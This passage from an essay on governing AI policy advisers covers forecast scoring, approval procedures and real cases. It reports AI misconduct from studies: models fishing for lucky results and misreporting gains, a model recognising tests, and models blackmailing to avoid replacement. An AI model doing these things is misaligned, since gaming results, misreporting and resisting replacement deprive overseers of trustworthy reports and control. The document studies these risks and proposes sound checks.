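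An AI policy adviser might write a report without a file it needed, such as last year's complaints about the tax system, and the report could still look complete. The authority should ask the adviser for a list of everything it tried to do and could not, and check part of that list against the computer's log of the work.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, found similar omissions when they asked two models to invent a better method for training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They compared the results with a recent human-devised method that the models had never seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and allowing for this reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

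Both models had repeated nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and their working notes show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The reports also exaggerated how original the methods were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. They studied one task, so their results can't show how often AI systems do this in policy work.

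An adviser could make a useless tax reform look beneficial by simulating it many times and reporting only the best result. Suppose the reform has no effect, and the result of each run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of ten runs will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. An authority should therefore ask how many times the adviser ran each simulation, and get all the results.

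Developers have written rules against overconfidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rank answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should be calibrated and open about how confident they are, and should not be deliberately vague. The tests of guessing and omissions show that models do not always follow these rules.

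Tests may also make the models look more honest than they are in ordinary use. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. An authority can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of the adviser's work, chosen after delivery.

### Scoring an adviser's confidence

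No single result can show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. An authority needs many forecasts to see whether the events an adviser called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. A common way to score such forecasts is to average

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated chance and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three advisers each forecast whether 100 reforms will succeed, and half of them do:

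| Adviser | Stated chance of success | Reforms that succeeded | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for 50 reforms, 20% for the other 50 | 40 of the first 50, 10 of the others | 0.16 |
| C | 95% for 50 reforms, 5% for the other 50 | 40 of the first 50, 10 of the others | 0.18 |

Advisers A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A does not help the authority choose between reforms. Adviser C is overconfident but still more useful than A, because the authority can learn to treat C's 95% as 80%.

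The authority should score ranges in a way that penalises both overconfidence and hedging. For an 80% range, it can add the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the range missed the result, so that lower scores are better. Suppose the new filing system raises on-time filing by 2 points. A forecast of −1 to 8 scores 9. A forecast of 3 to 6 is narrower, but it misses by 1 point and scores 13. A forecast of −50 to 50 scores 100. Over many forecasts, an adviser gets the best score by giving its honest 80% range.

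A short track record can easily mislead. If the claims an adviser calls 80% likely come true only 60% of the time, there is still a 17% chance that at least eight of the first ten will come true. An authority would need about 50 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence as large as that of GPT-5.1's ranges in Vivalt's test.

Few authorities carry out 50 major reforms, but they can ask for several forecasts about each one, such as how many traders will use the new system by March and how many will call the helpline. However, forecasts about the same reform tend to be right or wrong together. If an adviser makes ten forecasts about each of five reforms, and the correlation between errors within a reform is 0.3, the design effect from the earlier pilot calculation is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 50 forecasts give about as much information as 14 independent ones.

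The record also leaves out the proposals that the authority rejected. If it adopts only reforms that the adviser gives at least a 60% chance of success, it never learns whether those rated at 30% would have failed. Some will have gone ahead in other cities or countries, so the authority can ask the adviser to forecast reforms there too. Authorities that use the same adviser can also pool their records, provided they include every forecast. Even 50 results from ordinary tax and transport reforms are weak evidence about a forecast for an institution that nobody has tried. For such an institution, the authority should treat the stated chance as a rough judgement and check whether its decision would change if the true figure were 20 percentage points lower.

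## Who may approve the change

An AI adviser with a good forecasting record can help an authority judge whether a proposal will work, but not whether the authority has the right to impose the risks on other people. Suppose a new filing rule would save each of 900 traders £100 a year and cost each of another 100 traders £500. Together, the traders would gain £40,000. Even a perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't entitle the 900 to take £500 from each of the others. The 900 could each pay £56 into a fund that covers the losses and still be better off. Somebody has to decide whether to require those payments, and all 1,000 traders should be able to hold that person to account.

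### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools worked with Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who built an algorithm to set new start times. It balanced the cost of school buses against the district's other aims, such as letting teenagers sleep later and getting young children home before dark. The district also wanted to share the best times more fairly. Under the old timetable, white pupils were the only group whose most common start was between 8 and 9 a.m., and only 39% of them had it. The new timetable would have given that start to about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

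The timetable did well on the measures the district had chosen. But it moved 84% of start times, and some young children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. The school committee voted for the change on 6 December, a day before the district announced the actual times, as an opinion piece in the Bay State Banner complained. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the new times. On 22 December the superintendent withdrew the timetable in a letter that the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* prints in full. He wrote that the timetable had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

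The district had consulted about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff, but had not shown them clearly how their own schedules would change. A parent can want teenagers to sleep later without agreeing to a 7:15 start for a six-year-old. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation* describes the same problem in school zoning, where officials typically ask people for their preferences before showing them any workable map. Boston's families also had no way to get a single school's time changed. The district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers or a transfer to another school, according to Larkin (2017).

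The protest was a poor guide to how many families would be worse off. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito recalls signing a newspaper article against an algorithm's plan for school start times and later meeting the plan's designers. They showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, though white families make up about 15% of the school system. Ito came to think that the timetable was much better for most people and that satisfied families had probably paid less attention. But two civil rights organisations also opposed it, because poorer households have less freedom to rearrange their days. The algorithm had measured how fairly it distributed start times, which is different from how hard it would be for each family to adapt.

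Goodman points out that the researchers could have rerun the algorithm with more weight on stability, which would have reduced fairness. No calculation could show how much fairness to give up. The school committee had the authority to make that choice, but it voted before the public had seen the times.

Delarue and Martin changed their method when San Francisco's schools asked for help in 2020. Boston's algorithm had needed half an hour for each timetable. With Zhen Lian, they wrote a simpler one that took less than a minute, so officials could tick the constraints they cared about in a spreadsheet and see the result themselves, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. The researchers' paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that the district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. A survey a year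 later suggested that most parents and staff at elementary schools approved.

The new method was only part of the reason for the success. A state law required later starts, and pupils had been learning at home during the pandemic, so families had fewer routines to disrupt. People may also have come to accept what was already in place, as some did in Stockholm.

### Bills that chatbots draft

US congressional staff now use chatbots to draft bills. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text, then has to correct the drafts. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that an anonymous person who has advised the office told Politico this takes longer than writing a bill from scratch, though that is one person's judgement rather than a measurement.

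The office was already under strain. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every one that members introduced. It has hired many more lawyers since 2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22%. The mistakes they have to catch can be small. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions definitions of "state" that leave out Washington, DC, and tribal nations, which would exclude them from a grant to every state.

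People make such mistakes too. Ryan Calo, a law professor, says in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. Senior staff and then legislators check an intern's draft, and whether a chatbot's draft gets the same review matters more than who wrote the first version.

Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants to regulate how laws are drafted. She planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would void any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. Two-thirds of both houses and then the voters would have to approve the amendment. Krell did not explain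 how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decision-making, and Calo objects that such a ban has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom it applies.

Even in a simple case, it is hard to say whether an AI has replaced a human decision. Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot which families should get a grant, accepts its answer (those earning under $40,000), and votes for the bill. If the vote counts as a human decision, the amendment would never void anything. If accepting the figure without thinking about it counts as replacement, a court would have to work out what the legislator was thinking. Opponents could then challenge almost any law by alleging that a chatbot had chosen a number in it, and families might lose a grant they already relied on.

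Lobbyists also write bills that members adopt with few changes, and the amendment would leave those laws valid. Before a vote, a legislature could instead require a named member to explain each main figure in the bill and say who would lose from it. That rule would apply whether a lobbyist, an intern or an AI system wrote the text, so nobody would have to prove afterwards who did.

### A president's question to Gemini

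In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited an AI system to defend a decision he had already made. He wanted the heads of two agencies, one that investigates serious crimes and one that prosecutes them, to attend Cabinet meetings. His opponents said this would damage the investigators' independence, since their cases could involve the president or his government. Lee replied with a post headed "I asked Gemini", in which he shared an answer from Google's model that excluding the two heads contradicted the law placing their agencies under the president (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

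An opposition politician then asked Gemini whether attendance could weaken confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and got a warning that people might see their independence as compromised. Another accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern.

Both answers can be right, because one question was about the president's powers and the other was about the consequences of using them. The law may allow him to invite an investigator, and the invitation may still make people doubt the investigations. Neither answer settles whether he should invite one. Lee also had a personal stake, because his trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since he took office. Officials who rely on an AI system's answer should publish the exact question and let their opponents question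 the same system before the decision.

### Whether AI makes agencies easier to scrutinise

Legal scholar Nick Caputo argues that advanced AI could improve how government agencies gather information, reason and keep records, making the agencies easier to scrutinise. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) replies that this argument assumes an agency's published reasons are its real ones. If officials' incentives stay the same, Broughel expects AI to produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

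His main example is the American system of public comments. An agency must publish a proposed rule and consider what people write about it, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant comment. In a survey by Congress's audit office, almost all of 52 government offices reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to be hard to write, so it was a sign that the sender knew something and had something at stake. AI makes such comments easy for anyone to write.

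Suppose a firm can spend £10,000 on evidence for a comment to an agency, with a one in ten chance that the comment saves it £200,000. The comment is worth £20,000 on average, so the firm writes it. If thousands of convincing imitations cut that chance to one in fifty, the comment is worth only £4,000, so the firm doesn't write it and the agency loses its best information. The agency could limit the damage by asking for the underlying data and the sender's identity, which are harder to invent than fluent prose. Comments were being faked before chatbots made plausible text almost free. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

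Caputo answers that Congress, courts and the public could use advanced AI to check the agencies, though he accepts that legal reforms are probably needed too. This works better for repeated decisions than for single ones. Suppose a minister promises a factory owner an exemption by phone, then orders a 200-page justification. A critic's AI system could find errors in the 200 pages but no trace of the call. It could also compare 500 exemptions and find that factories in ministers' own districts get them more often than the published criteria would predict. Redesigning an institution is usually a single decision, so there is no such pattern to find. An authority can help by keeping every request it made to its AI adviser, since a request to "write the case for this plan" shows that officials had already chosen the plan.

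### Shared errors, interests and neglected checks

If many governments consult the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose 20 governments seek advice on a tax reform, and each has a 10% chance of getting a seriously flawed design. If their advisers err independently, an average of two governments adopt a flawed design, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in 100,000. If all 20 rely on one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 10% chance that they all adopt a flawed design. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared model is wrong, no government has a better design for the others to copy.

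There is no direct count of such shared failures, but officials choose from a short list of products. The House of Representatives has conditionally approved tools including Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, according to Roll Call (2026). Consulting a second company's model removes only part of the risk. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An authority should therefore also ask a few people to write down their own proposals before they see the AI system's.

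The developer may also have a stake in the advice. Congressional staff use chatbots to draft bills, and the companies that make those chatbots would have to obey any law that regulates AI. A developer earns more from an institution that needs constant adjustment by its model than from a simple rule that runs by itself. A stake does not prove that the advice is slanted, but an authority can test whether it is. It can show the model 100 pairs of equally good proposals, choosing at random which proposal in each pair uses the developer's product and which uses a rival's. If the model picks the proposal that uses its developer's product in 70 of the pairs, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

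The model might favour plans that keep it in use. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, placed 16 models in invented office scenarios, and some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The scenarios left the models few other options, so they can't show how often a model advising on policy would slant a report. The results are still reason enough not to let a model judge whether the authority should renew that model's contract.

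Officials may also stop checking, and a more accurate system can make this worse. Suppose people's drafts contain ten errors per hundred clauses and reviewers catch nine, which leaves one. If an AI system's drafts contain four, but reviewers who have come to trust it catch only half, two are left.

In the summer of 2026 a congresswoman's office filed a summary of an amendment to the defence bill with the words "Claude responded:" still in the first line. She said most staff use such tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Evidently nobody read that line before filing the summary, though one case can't show how common this is. Congress also has fewer people to check such text than it once did. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies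 has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Most of that decline happened long before chatbots, so it helps to explain why staff turn to them.

An authority can test its reviewers by planting ten known errors in drafts and counting how many they find. If they find six, they are probably missing about 40% of real errors of the same kind.

### Consent to a trial

People can object to a trial even when they would accept either of the policies it compares. In 2019 Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from health care to poverty. Participants often thought it appropriate to impose either policy A or policy B on everyone, but inappropriate to assign people to A or B at random to find out which worked better.

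Ordinary disagreement about the policies could produce this result. If 20 people in 100 object to A and a different 20 object to B, 40 may object to a trial that includes both, even if none of them objects to experiments. Heck and colleagues tested this explanation in 2020 by asking the same people about both policies and the trial. Many approved of both policies but still objected to a trial comparing them.

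A minister who abandons a trial because people object to it will impose an untested policy on everyone instead, and learn less from it. But people have good reason to be wary of trials, because officials may experiment on those least able to refuse. Any lottery to choose towns for a pilot should therefore include rich towns as well as poor ones.

Medical researchers usually ask each patient for consent, which is impossible for a road charge or a court procedure that covers a whole town. Where people can opt out, the authority should let them, although lower take-up means the trial needs more people. Where they can't, an accountable body has to consent on their behalf. It should do so in public, after people have seen what the trial would mean for them and been told whether an AI system designed the rules.

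### Who decides, stops and pays

The more harm a proposal could do, the more independent its approvers should be of the people who proposed it. Stopping a change should be easier than starting one, and the career of the person who can stop it should not depend on its success. An AI system may pause a change automatically where a pause is safe, but only a person should be able to restart or extend the change. Neither the system nor its developer should have a vote on approval.

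Too many vetoes would protect bad rules. If five groups can each block a proposal, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, only about a third of proposals survive, however good they are. Anyone who uses a veto should therefore have to give reasons by a fixed date. The authority should set aside money for compensation before the change begins, because those who gain from the change have little reason to pay afterwards.

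The table applies these principles to the classes of proposal described earlier. Boston's timetable would have needed more than the routine procedure, and the school committee would have voted only after every family had seen the new hours for its own school.

| Class of change | Who decides | Who can veto | Who may stop it | Who compensates those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A named official who runs the institution | The official's superior, or a legal adviser if the change exceeds the official's powers | Any duty manager, once the result in the stop rule occurs | The institution, from its ordinary budget |
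| Trial first | A minister or public board, once for the pilot and again for each extension | The legislature or city council, and an ethics reviewer for the pilot | An evaluator with no stake in the result | The authority, from a fund it sets up before the pilot |
| High-risk | The legislature, after a public review by people who did not commission the proposal | A court, if the change violates rights; representatives of those most at risk can send it back once | An independent body with the power and money to restore the old rules | The government, from money the law reserves, without victims having to prove fault |
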